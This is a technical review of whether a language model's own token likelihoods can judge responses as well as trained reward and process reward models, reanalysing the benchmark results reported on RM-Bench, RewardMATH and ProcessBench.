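Most of the evidence that likelihoods can beat trained reward models comes from one table. Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, where a judge must score the better of two responses higher. They computed the reward from the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and compared it with four trained reward models from RM-Bench's original results. They also used the same Qwen model as a judge in three other ways. In the first, they took the verdict probability, here the probability of "YES" when the model is asked whether a response is good. In another, they showed the model both responses and asked whether the second was better. In the last, they asked it for a score from 1 to 10.

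| Judge | Average | Math | Code | Chat | Safety | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 84.7 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| Verdict probability | 64.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 60.1 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 70.7 |
| Pairwise question | 61.4 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 62.3 | 70.3 |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 44.2 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 42.7 | 75.5 | 57.7 | 43.8 | 57.7 |
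| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 69.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 74.7 | 89.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 71.2 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-distill | 67.4 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 62.4 | 88.1 | 48.4 | 71.5 | 82.2 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 63.8 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 66.4 | 85.4 | 37.7 | 66.7 | 86.9 |

The endogenous reward's average is 0.1 points above Skywork's and 0.7 above Nemotron's. RM-Bench has only 1,327 prompts, and sampling error alone could move these averages by a point or more, so the result is a tie. A tie is still impressive because Skywork's model had the highest average in RM-Bench's original results, and Nemotron has more than forty times as many parameters as the Qwen model.

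### A lead in chat and a deficit in reasoning

The endogenous reward's advantage comes entirely from chat, where it scored 84.7 and the best of the four trained models scored 71.2. Over the other three domains it averaged 67.0, below Skywork (70.3), GRM (69.0) and Nemotron (68.9). It scored 56.7 in mathematics and 53.2 in code, where guessing would give 50, and three of the four trained models scored higher in each. The comparison leaves out the trained models that were best at mathematics. Of the top 20 models in Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench results, 17 scored above 56.7 in mathematics, and InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 71.4.

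The way RM-Bench's pairs were built suggests a reason for the difference. In chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, then inserted a factual error when given a prompt with 23 examples of corrupted sentences. The bad response therefore contains something a language model would not normally write there, such as "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and a low token probability is a good sign of that. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and RM-Bench pairs one right answer with one wrong one. The errors in these wrong answers are GPT-4o's own mistakes, so a wrong solution can be predictable throughout. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is correct, the chat score mostly measures the detection of planted errors and is weak evidence of the ability to judge reasoning.

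The verdict probability scored higher than the endogenous reward on mathematics, 58.5 against 56.7, and on the hard pairs, 57.8 against 49.4. The mathematics difference is small and could be noise. But both scores come from the same model, so the likelihoods of the response had no clear advantage here over asking the model for a verdict.

The verdict probability's overall average is lower partly because of its 36.8 on code, well below chance. Ties may be responsible. RM-Bench counts a pair as correct only if the good response scores strictly higher, and a confident model could give "YES" a probability so close to 1 for both responses that the stored numbers are equal. Ties are an even likelier explanation for the 15.5 that the whole-number marks earned on code. Counting a tie as half right would be fairer to these judges and might close some of the gap. (The marks' 57.7 on the hard pairs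 is probably a misprint, since it repeats the easy score. A value of 31.1 would fit the reported average.)

The endogenous reward also has the usual bias towards detailed, formatted responses. It scored 86.9 on the easy pairs and only 49.4 on the hard ones, even though the expected bias towards short responses should have helped it on the hard pairs. This is possibly because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, like most chat models, tends to write detailed, formatted answers and so assigns their openings a higher probability. The scoring rule would also weaken the penalty on length, because it gives very little weight to most tokens after the opening.

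### Two ways to average the same scores

The reported average for the endogenous reward is 70.2, but its four domain scores average 71.5. The official RM-Bench rule weights the four domains equally, and the trained models' averages follow it. The 70.2 average appears to weight every prompt equally instead. RM-Bench has 529 prompts on mathematics, 441 on safety, 228 on code and 129 on chat, and weighting the domain scores by those numbers gives 70.3. The same calculation comes within half a point of the reported averages for the other three uses of the Qwen model.

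The headline comparison therefore seems to set one kind of average against another. Applying each rule to every judge gives the following results:

| Judge | Domains weighted equally | Prompts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-distill | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 63.8 | 64.2 |

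The endogenous reward leads Skywork by 1.4 points under the official rule, a larger lead than Li and colleagues reported, but trails it by 1.8 when every prompt counts equally. The order depends on the weight given to chat, which makes up a quarter of the first average and a tenth of the second. The easy, normal and hard columns probably have the same inconsistency, which makes small differences there between the Qwen judges and the trained models unreliable.

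### Half the weight on the first 49 tokens

The benchmark score is a weighted sum of token rewards, whereas the theory describes a plain sum. Li and colleagues multiply the reward of token h by 0.93^(h−1) or 0.03, whichever is larger. The first token has a weight of 1, the tenth 0.52, the thirtieth 0.12, and every token from the fiftieth onwards 0.03. In a response of 500 tokens, the first 49 have about half the total weight (13.9 of 27.4), and the first ten alone have 27 percent.

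The weights are meant to account for early tokens' influence on later ones, but the derivation already does this by including the later tokens' rewards in the sum. The weights also leave value terms in the score that would otherwise cancel. These terms would cancel again if the token reward were Q(s_h, a_h) − 0.93 V(s_{h+1}) and there were no floor at 0.03, but the paper's reward formula doesn't include the 0.93 factor.

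The weighting matters most when an error comes late. Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution differ in only two places. At token 3, near the opening, the incorrect solution's word scores 0.2 higher. At token 300, the incorrect solution has an arithmetic error that lowers its score by 3. The plain sum ranks the correct solution higher by 2.8. The weights reduce the early advantage to 0.17 and the penalty for the error to 0.09, so the incorrect solution ranks higher.

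An example from RM-Bench's code domain shows how this can happen. The task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The incorrect program uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14 instead of 15. In the detailed versions, both responses first introduce the task and convert the input to a number, and they don't deal with halves until about 40 to 50 tokens in. By then, most of the token weight has already gone to earlier tokens. The rule suits the safety domain much better, because a refusal is usually obvious from the first few words.

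For their other preference tests and for reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues used 0.95 and no floor. With these values, the first 49 tokens of a long response carry about 92 percent of the weight and the first 100 carry more than 99 percent, so the final answer of a long solution has practically no effect on its score. Li and colleagues don't explain why they used different values on different tasks. If they chose the RM-Bench values by trying several on RM-Bench itself, that choice could easily account for a lead of a tenth of a point.

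### Preferences that vary with the prompt

Two further tests by Li and colleagues concern users' preferences more than correctness. In each Multifaceted-Bench pair, the better response depends on an instruction describing what a particular user wants. The endogenous reward picked the preferred response 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 56.9 percent for the pairwise question. It came first on all five parts of the benchmark, with scores between 55.0 and 63.2, though it led by only 0.3 points on one part. The test included no trained reward model.

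The other test uses field-specific preferences. An academic prompt brought accuracy on academic answers to 77 percent, and matching prompts also gave the highest accuracy in the other three fields, at 72 percent for entertainment, 69 for business, and 63 for literature and art. The effect was sometimes small, as on business pairs, where the academic prompt reached 67 percent, two points less than the business prompt. A prompt can change what the endogenous reward favours, which is harder with an ordinary reward model that produces one fixed kind of score.

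### The plain log-probability on the same benchmark

RM-Bench had already tested something closer to the score in the theorem, using models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward implied by a DPO model is its log-probability for a response minus that of a reference model, usually the model from which training started. Tülu 2 DPO 13B in the table above is a judge of this type. The subtraction resembles the contrastive score, except that the two models differ in training instead of size.

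When no reference model is available, Liu and colleagues drop the second term, leaving only the DPO model's sequence log-probability. They compare both versions on four 13-billion-parameter Tülu models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and include ordinary reward models trained on the same data.

| Preference data | Log-probability alone | Minus the reference model | Ordinary reward model |
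|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

The log-probability alone did no better than guessing on average. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability added 6 to 14 points and put the DPO models ahead of the ordinary reward models. Length could account for much of this. A judge that always picked the shorter response would get nearly all the hard pairs right and nearly all the easy ones wrong, for an average of about 50%. The reference model has a similar bias towards short responses, so the subtraction removes most of it.

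This is a problem for the endogenous reward, because the proof covers the plain sum. The Tülu models are older and weaker than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and DPO trains the difference between two models' log-probabilities, not the log-probability alone. A newer model might do much better on the plain sum. The rise from about 50 to 70.2 could come from the better model, the token weights, or the value terms that those weights leave in the score. Li and colleagues report no unweighted result on RM-Bench that would separate these explanations.

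### Newer trained reward models

Li and colleagues took their four trained models from RM-Bench's 2024 results, but better ones existed before they published their paper in June 2025. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, scores 75.4. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, reported a much larger improvement the following month. They trained eight reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs that people and language models had selected together.

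| Judge | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.2 | 49.4 | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.4 | 54.0 | 80.0 | 92.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4 | 54.8 | 78.0 | 90.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 70.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

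The smallest model has less than a tenth of the Qwen judge's parameters but beats the endogenous reward under both ways of averaging. The paper doesn't break these scores down by domain. But if the four domains count equally, the model with the best average, 96.0, must score at least 84 on mathematics even if it makes all its mistakes there, compared with 56.7 for the endogenous reward.

These results also show that trained reward models don't have to be weak on hard pairs, as the older ones are. *Patterning in Practice* raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on hard pairs from 42.4 to 56.6 percent by reweighting its existing training pairs. Its accuracy on easy pairs fell by 14 points, and its overall average barely changed. In the Skywork models, better data improved accuracy at all three difficulty levels.

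The training data took a lot of work to produce, however. Most of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models learned from 26 million curated pairs, and the model that scored 96.0 also learned from additional pairs whose labels the developers had reversed. People following a strict protocol checked some of the early data, which helped more than automatic selection by language models alone. A likelihood judge needs no such data, but far fewer pairs may be enough for a trained model to beat it. In an early version of the project, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs passed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, on an average of six benchmarks.

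The original comparison still shows that an existing 7-billion-parameter chat model, with no training as a judge, roughly matched the best trained reward models in RM-Bench's first results. This is useful to someone who has no preference data and mainly wants to catch factual errors in short answers, but it is poor evidence for replacing reward models in mathematics or code, where the endogenous reward was already behind in 2025. The strongest language-model judges have also improved. *Skill-RM* (2026), which equips a language model with an "agent skill" for evaluation, reaches 91.5 on RM-Bench with Qwen3.5-27B.

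*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. The judge usually sees one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing earns 25 percent. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, whereas RM-Bench takes its mathematics and code prompts from public benchmarks, which a language model may have seen in training. This especially matters for a likelihood judge, because it gives familiar text a higher probability whether or not it can assess the reasoning. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2 overall and 77.6 on its mathematics part, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judges through written choices or ratings, scores 89.8 on mathematics. Li and colleagues cite RewardBench 2 but give no score on it for the endogenous reward.

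One part of RewardBench 2 would be an especially informative test of likelihood judges. It contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A judge has to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and score the correct answers closer to each other than to the incorrect ones. A likelihood judge will tend to score "red" higher than "indigo" because people write "red" more often.

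## Picking the one correct solution on RewardMATH

The endogenous reward weights the opening of a response most heavily, whereas answer confidence counts only the final answer. Du and colleagues tested answer confidence on RewardMATH, where a judge must pick the one correct solution out of ten. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, it picked correctly on 27.12 percent of the problems. The same model did worse using the verdict probability (16.56 percent), a written score (13.25 percent), or the perplexity of the whole solution (2.07 percent).

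Two of those alternatives were unlikely to do well. The prompt for the written mark offers up to five points for qualities such as relevance, organisation and sounding like an AI assistant, but none for correct mathematics. With ten solutions and six possible marks, ties are also unavoidable. The prompt for the verdict probability tells the model to check the solution step by step in writing before it answers "Yes" or "No". The written check usually determines the answer, so the probability of "Yes" is likely to be close to 0 or 1 and to separate the candidates poorly. Du and colleagues give no result for requesting the verdict without the written check.

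Written marks generally do badly on this benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that most language models scored near zero because they gave every solution the same mark, though the GPT-4 family was an exception. GPT-4o scored 25.98 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15.32. Answer confidence from a 7-billion-parameter model therefore did about as well as written marks from one of the strongest models of 2024.

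### Trained reward models of the same size

Du and colleagues say that answer confidence surpasses most trained reward models. They compare it with 13 published models, using scores from the original RewardMATH results. *AceMath* gives scores for several math-specific reward models that Du and colleagues leave out.

| Size of judge | Answer confidence | Best trained model in Du and colleagues' comparison | Best mathematics-specific model in *AceMath* |
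|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion | 27.12 | 37.27 (Internlm2-7b-reward) | 57.76 (AceMath-7B-RM) |
| 14–20 billion | 32.71 | 33.95 (Internlm2-20b-reward) | none |
| 32–34 billion | 40.17 | 18.43 (ReasonEval-34B) | none |
| 72 billion | 38.51 | none | 68.94 (AceMath-72B-RM) |

At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the claim holds for the models that Du and colleagues chose. Answer confidence beat eight of the nine published reward models, including all three PRMs, the best of which scored 20.29. Some of these wins are narrow. RewardMATH has 483 problems, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), so answer confidence led the next model, GRM-Llama3-8B at 24.43, by 13 problems. It lost to Internlm2-7b-reward by 49 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance.

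The larger judges did better. The 32-billion-parameter model had the highest score in the comparison, 14 problems ahead of Internlm2-7b-reward, a trained model with less than a quarter of its parameters. The 72-billion-parameter model was six problems ahead of that model. Sampling error on each score is about two points, so both judges roughly tied with Internlm2-7b-reward. The 32-billion-parameter judge clearly beat ReasonEval-34B, the only trained model of its size.

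Among mathematics-specific reward models, AceMath-7B-RM scored more than twice as high as answer confidence at the same size, and at 72 billion parameters the gap is 30 points. Another model of that size, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, scored 68.53. The low PRM scores in Du and colleagues' table are also unrepresentative, because Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B reached 51.34. All of these scores were public by December 2024, ten months before Du and colleagues' paper.

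The comparison favours the trained models in one respect, because the AceMath reward models started from language models already specialised in mathematics, whereas the judges in Du and colleagues' table are general-purpose. Answer confidence might well score higher with a mathematics model as the judge. But the trained models took a lot of data and computing power to make. The AceMath team collected six responses to each of 356,000 problems and used 256 H100 processors to train the larger model. They didn't need people to mark the solutions, since most of the labels came from comparing final answers with those of GPT-4o-mini.

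### Why perplexity falls below chance

Perplexity picked the correct solution on 10 of 483 problems, or about 2 percent. Du and colleagues attribute this low score to the many irrelevant tokens that perplexity includes. That could explain a score close to 10 percent, but not, by itself, one this far below it. Machine-written solutions to these problems average about 400 tokens. In a solution of that length, one blunder with a probability of 0.001 lowers the mean log-probability by only 0.017, which is less than the effect of making every token 2 percent less probable. Differences in wording therefore outweigh the error, and the judge chooses for reasons unrelated to correctness. A judge that chooses this way should still be right about one time in ten.

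To do so badly, the judge must be picking up some difference between the correct and wrong solutions that makes it favor the wrong ones. Authorship is the obvious candidate, since the correct solutions are all GPT-4 rewrites of human ones and the wrong solutions come from a pool of 14 models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a very similar set in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They showed GPT-4o the human solution and told it to write its own, step by step. About a tenth of their wrong solutions came from Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, an older relative of Du and colleagues' judge, and only 5 percent came from GPT-4o.

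A rewritten solution can keep the human author's approach, which may not be the one a language model would take. In one RewardMATH item, the task is to find x when 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361 = x. Most of the wrong solutions use direct addition. The correct one computes the middle term as 798, then uses the fact that 441 and 361 are the squares of 21 and 19 to rewrite the sum as 40². This detour would have a low probability under a model that favors direct addition.

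The difference in predictability needn't be large, because the correct solution has to score higher than all nine wrong ones. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong solutions, the correct one comes first 2 percent of the time when its average is 0.86 standard deviations lower. It would still score higher than any single wrong solution about 27 percent of the time. On the same assumption, answer confidence, which picks the correct solution 27.12 percent of the time, would score it above any single wrong one about 71 percent of the time. Length is a less likely cause, because perplexity already divides by the number of tokens, and the rewrites and wrong solutions in the 2025 set had similar lengths.

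The 2.07 may also be due to the direction of the ranking, because Du and colleagues never state whether they counted low or high perplexity as good. If they chose the solution with the highest perplexity, 2.07 means that the correct solution was almost never the most surprising of the ten, and low perplexity might turn out to be a decent judge. Their test on MATH500 gives some reason to suspect this. Choosing by perplexity there gave much worse results than taking a single answer, and authorship can't explain that because the same model wrote all the candidates. Until someone repeats the experiment with the direction stated, the 2.07 is weak evidence against whole-solution likelihoods.

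Authorship could also affect answer confidence, though less directly. GPT-4's rewrites lead clearly to their answers, while some of the wrong solutions are incoherent. One of the nine wrong solutions in the example subtracts 1233 from both sides and concludes that x = 0. A judge could give this answer a low probability because the text is incoherent, even if it couldn't solve for x. The 2025 paper includes a design that would help separate these possibilities, using three correct and three wrong solutions per problem from the same pool of models. Results from this design were among the best predictors of how trained reward models performed in use, but the paper doesn't apply it to untrained judges.

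### Does a confident answer mean a correct one?

Du and colleagues argue that answer confidence improves with the model, starting from the assumption that a stronger model is more likely to produce a correct solution. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that writes more correct solutions of its own isn't necessarily better at scoring the same solutions as another model. Suppose two models both put the answer their reasoning reached in the answer box with probability 0.99. The weaker one reasons correctly half the time and the stronger one 80 percent of the time, so they solve about 50 and 79 percent of problems. But both give any finished solution an answer confidence of 0.99, whether its reasoning is right or wrong, so the stronger model is no better as a judge.

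In the item with 441 and 361, seven of the nine wrong solutions give a final answer that repeats a number they have just stated. One of them takes 2(21)(19) to be 800, correctly adds this to 441 and 361 to get 1602, and then gives 1602 as its answer. The answer is easy to predict because it already appears in the working. The correct solution's working stops at 40², and the squared value appears only in the answer, so that answer may be slightly harder to predict. Du and colleagues publish no confidences for this item, but they publish one for a correct solution to a question about drawing a heart from a deck of cards. Its last line of working reaches 13/52, and the answer, 1/4, has a confidence of only 0.917. A wrong solution that had already written out its answer could plausibly score higher.

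Still, 27 percent is well above chance, and the score mostly rises with the size of the judge, so answer confidence does tell us something about correctness. Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.83, across eight models, between how well a model solves problems and how well it judges solutions. A capable model is probably somewhat less likely to copy a false result than a true one, because it still gives some probability to the answer it would have reached itself. Memorization may also contribute, because the MATH problems have been public since 2021.

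The same model could pick the correct solution much more often by solving the problem itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 356 of the 500 problems (71.2 percent) in MATH500, the set from which RewardMATH takes its problems. Even if it solved all 17 of the problems that RewardMATH omits, it would solve 339 of the remaining 483. A judge that wrote its own solution and then chose the candidate with the same answer would therefore score at least 70 percent, above every trained model in the table. The only thing this requires beyond what answer confidence needs is the time to write one solution. By that standard, answer confidence recovers well under half of what the model can work out about which solution is correct.

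The argument also assumes that a right answer means a correct solution, which is reasonable for problems at this level. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check both the reasoning and the answers of several models on MATH-500, and the two checks very rarely disagreed. The assumption often fails on harder problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human experts marked solutions to olympiad-style problems. Models trained with rewards for correct answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, got 80.1 percent of the answers right but only 39.7 percent of the reasoning, so even a perfect judge of final answers would approve many bad solutions.

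### Choosing from sixteen samples

RewardMATH is artificial because the model judges solutions it didn't write, and exactly one of them is right. Du and colleagues also ran a more practical test, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem and then scored them. It sampled the solutions at a temperature of 1.0, which means drawing tokens directly from its own probabilities. Best-of-16 uses the answer from the highest-scoring solution. Weighted voting counts each solution as a vote for its answer, weighted by its score.

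| Score | Best-of-16 | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 72.2 | 79.2 |
| Verdict probability | 67.4 | 78.8 |
| Written mark | 64.0 | 78.2 |
| Perplexity | 55.8 | 79.0 |

Answer confidence was the only score to beat the model's single-answer accuracy of 71.2 percent, and it gained only five problems while requiring the model to generate 16 times as much text. This comparison may somewhat understate the gain from choosing by answer confidence, because Du and colleagues don't say how they sampled the single answer, and a lower temperature usually gives better results. A judge that gives most candidates the same mark chooses nearly at random, so the written mark's accuracy of 64.0 percent suggests that a typical sample in this test was right less than 71.2 percent of the time. Answer confidence might then have gained as much as eight points over a random choice.

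Plain majority voting reached 78.2 without a judge, six points more than the best of the four scores. Weighting the votes by answer confidence raised this to 79.2, a gain of five problems that could easily be noise. Weighting by perplexity reached 79.0, even though perplexity was the worst way to choose a single solution. Weights only matter when two answers are close in the voting, so weighted voting barely distinguishes a good judge from a bad one.

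### Training for confidence in correct answers

Du and colleagues then train the judge with a method they call CRew-DPO. The model writes 30 solutions to each problem in the MATH training set. They pair its correct solutions with its incorrect ones, keep the ten pairs per problem with the largest difference in answer confidence, and use direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the correct solution in each pair. One round raised the RewardMATH score from 27.12 to 36.02, and a second raised it to 38.72. This put the 7-billion-parameter model level with Internlm2-7b-reward and with the 72-billion-parameter model from its own family that had not had CRew-DPO training.

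The method requires the correct answer to every training problem, so the resulting judge now depends on labels. The model's score as a judge rose in both rounds, but its own accuracy at solving MATH500 problems rose from 71.2 to 75.0 in the first round and fell back to 71.4 in the second.

Choosing pairs by confidence seems to matter. Ordinary preference training on randomly chosen pairs reached only 29.19, and fine-tuning on the model's correct solutions reached 29.81 after two rounds. Most of the improvement seems to depend on training on problems similar to RewardMATH's. When Du and colleagues trained on GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic instead, the RewardMATH score was 30.43 after one round and 29.81 after two, no better than plain fine-tuning on correct GSM8K solutions.

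Du and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the first-round data, starting from the same Qwen model. It scored 6.83 on RewardMATH, compared with 36.02 for answer confidence after training on those data. They take this as evidence that answer confidence makes better use of the model's existing knowledge, but it is at least as likely that the data suited the classifier badly. The Qwen model wrote every training example, and the examples were selected for their answer confidence, whereas the correct solutions in RewardMATH are GPT-4's rewrites of human ones. A classifier trained to recognize Qwen's correct solutions could easily score a wrong solution higher if its style was more familiar, which would explain a score below chance. The AceMath reward models also consist of a language model with a trained scoring layer, but they were trained on solutions from 14 different models,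 and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 57.76.

Du and colleagues also used answer confidence to select training data. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Base on correct solutions to the MATH training problems, using either those with the highest confidence or those with the lowest. The low-confidence solutions produced the better model with each of three judges used to compute the scores. Du and colleagues suggest that low-confidence solutions are more varied.

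## Finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench

In the third benchmark, ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested a likelihood judge on it in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They used the verdict probability, but asked for a verdict after every step instead of once at the end.

### From step verdicts to an error position

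The judge is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Its instructions tell it to answer "+" if a step is correct and "-" if it is not, without any explanation. The model never actually answers, because Gadetsky and colleagues fill in the marks themselves and look up how probable the model finds them. To score the possibility that step j is the first error, they put a "+" after every earlier step and a "-" after step j, and add up the log-probabilities of those marks:

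$$S(j)=\log p_j^{-}+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two marks after a step, rescaled to add up to 1. To score the possibility that nothing is wrong, the method puts a "+" after every step and sums log p⁺ over the steps. The judge's answer is the possibility with the highest score.

Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.90 after the first step of a three-step solution, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third.

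| First error | Marks | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | −2.30 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | + − | −0.11 − 0.92 = −1.02 | 0.36 |
| Step 3 | + + − | −0.11 − 0.51 − 0.80 = −1.41 | 0.24 |
| None | + + + | −0.11 − 0.51 − 0.60 = −1.21 | 0.30 |

The judge picks step 2, even though the model gives that step a probability above 0.5 of being correct. A rule that rejects the first step with a probability below 0.5 would have accepted the whole solution. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the method gives a complete distribution over error positions, and it needs no cut-off. It also needs only one pass over the solution, with a "+" after each step, because every score assumes that the earlier steps have a "+".

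The drawback is that the judge is more likely to report an error in a longer solution, even when the model is equally unsure of each step. If the model gives "+" a probability of 0.8 after every step, a five-step solution has a 33 percent chance of being free of errors. This is higher than the 20 percent chance of an error in step 1, so the judge reports no error. For a nine-step solution, the chance of no errors falls to 13 percent, and the judge reports an error in step 1.

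### Worse than the same model's written critiques

The untrained judge had an F1 of 49.8 on GSM8K, 42.8 on MATH, 29.4 on OlympiadBench and 26.6 on Omni-MATH. The mean was 37.2, far above the 10 to 16 percent expected from guessing. Gadetsky and colleagues call this baseline "LLM-as-a-Judge", although it doesn't generate any text.

Zheng and colleagues had already tested the same model by prompting it to write a critique of each solution, paragraph by paragraph, and then give the number of the first wrong paragraph. With a single critique per solution, it scored 63.3, 55.2, 44.0 and 39.4 on the four parts of the benchmark, a mean of 50.5. A majority vote over eight critiques raised the mean to 52.2. The prompts differ, so the gap of 13 points doesn't come only from the writing, but it is large and appears on all four parts. Evidently, the model either has information about which steps are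 wrong that its immediate "+" and "-" probabilities don't capture, or can work it out by writing before it answers.

The verdict probability is especially poor at recognising correct solutions. It accepted 75 percent of them on GSM8K and only 44 percent on Omni-MATH, whereas the written critiques accepted 94 and 73 percent. The rule's bias against long solutions could partly explain this, since correct solutions average about five steps on GSM8K and between seven and nine on the two olympiad-level sets. But the olympiad-level problems are also harder, and Gadetsky and colleagues don't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

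### Trained PRMs from 27 to 78

The likelihood judge's score of 37.2 beats some trained PRMs but not the best ones. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own model with several that score lower than the judge, including RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B at 28.4 and EurusPRM at 31.3. Much better PRMs already existed, and the strongest come from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

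| Judge | Source of training labels | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Sampled continuations | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers | 47.3 | 35.7 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 31.3 |
| FreePRM | Final answers | 74.2 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 53.0 |
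| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People's marks for each step | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations, checked by a language model | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations, checked by a language model | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The likelihood judge's wins reflect bad labels in the PRMs' training data more than the strength of likelihoods. The Qwen team trained several PRMs from one starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using different labels. With Math-Shepherd's automatically generated labels, the PRM scored 28.9. It caught only 4 percent of the errors on Omni-MATH because it approved nearly everything. With labels from PRM800K, a large set of solutions that people marked step by step, it scored 56.5, and with the team's own labels it scored 73.5. The likelihood judge also has about twice as many parameters as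 the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models it beats.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM shows that good labels don't have to come from people. Its developers sampled eight continuations from each step and counted the step as wrong only if none of them reached the right answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote critiques of the same solutions, and the developers discarded every solution on which the two methods disagreed about the error. In a trial with 860,000 solutions, this filter kept about 40 percent. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scores higher on ProcessBench than the 72-billion-parameter model that helped label its data, which scores 61.2 when it writes critiques.

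FreePRM needs less supervision, using only the correctness of final answers. It labels every step as right if the final answer is right and as wrong otherwise. These step labels are often wrong, and FreePRM lets the model put some of its probability on a third option, "buffer", when a step is ambiguous. It scores 16 points higher than the likelihood judge with half the parameters, although it starts from a model specialised in mathematics.

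Progress on this benchmark has been slow since early 2025. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall in its comparison. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM that reads the whole solution before writing an analysis of each step. The 14-billion-parameter version scores 75.8, slightly below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. All of these PRMs score below o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model that scored 87.9 just by writing critiques. Newer reasoning models probably score higher.

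### Training on the model's own verdicts

Gadetsky and colleagues mainly use the verdict probability as a baseline for uPRM, their unsupervised PRM. uPRM is trained, though without labels of any kind, so its results aren't evidence for untrained likelihoods.

The training signal is a joint score for several solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues put about 13 solutions into one long text, each with marks for a proposed error position, and have Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct compute the probability of every mark given everything before it. For N solutions with proposed positions j₁ to j_N, the score is

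$$S(j_1,\dots,j_N)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S\big(j_n \mid \text{solutions } 1,\dots,n-1 \text{ and their marks}\big)$$

The earlier solutions and their verdicts serve as examples for judging the later ones, although nobody has checked whether those verdicts are right. If a proposed set of verdicts treats an algebra slip as wrong in one solution and the same slip as correct in the next, the model should give the second verdict a lower probability. The highest joint score should therefore go to a consistent set of verdicts, and Gadetsky and colleagues assume that the most consistent set is close to the true one.

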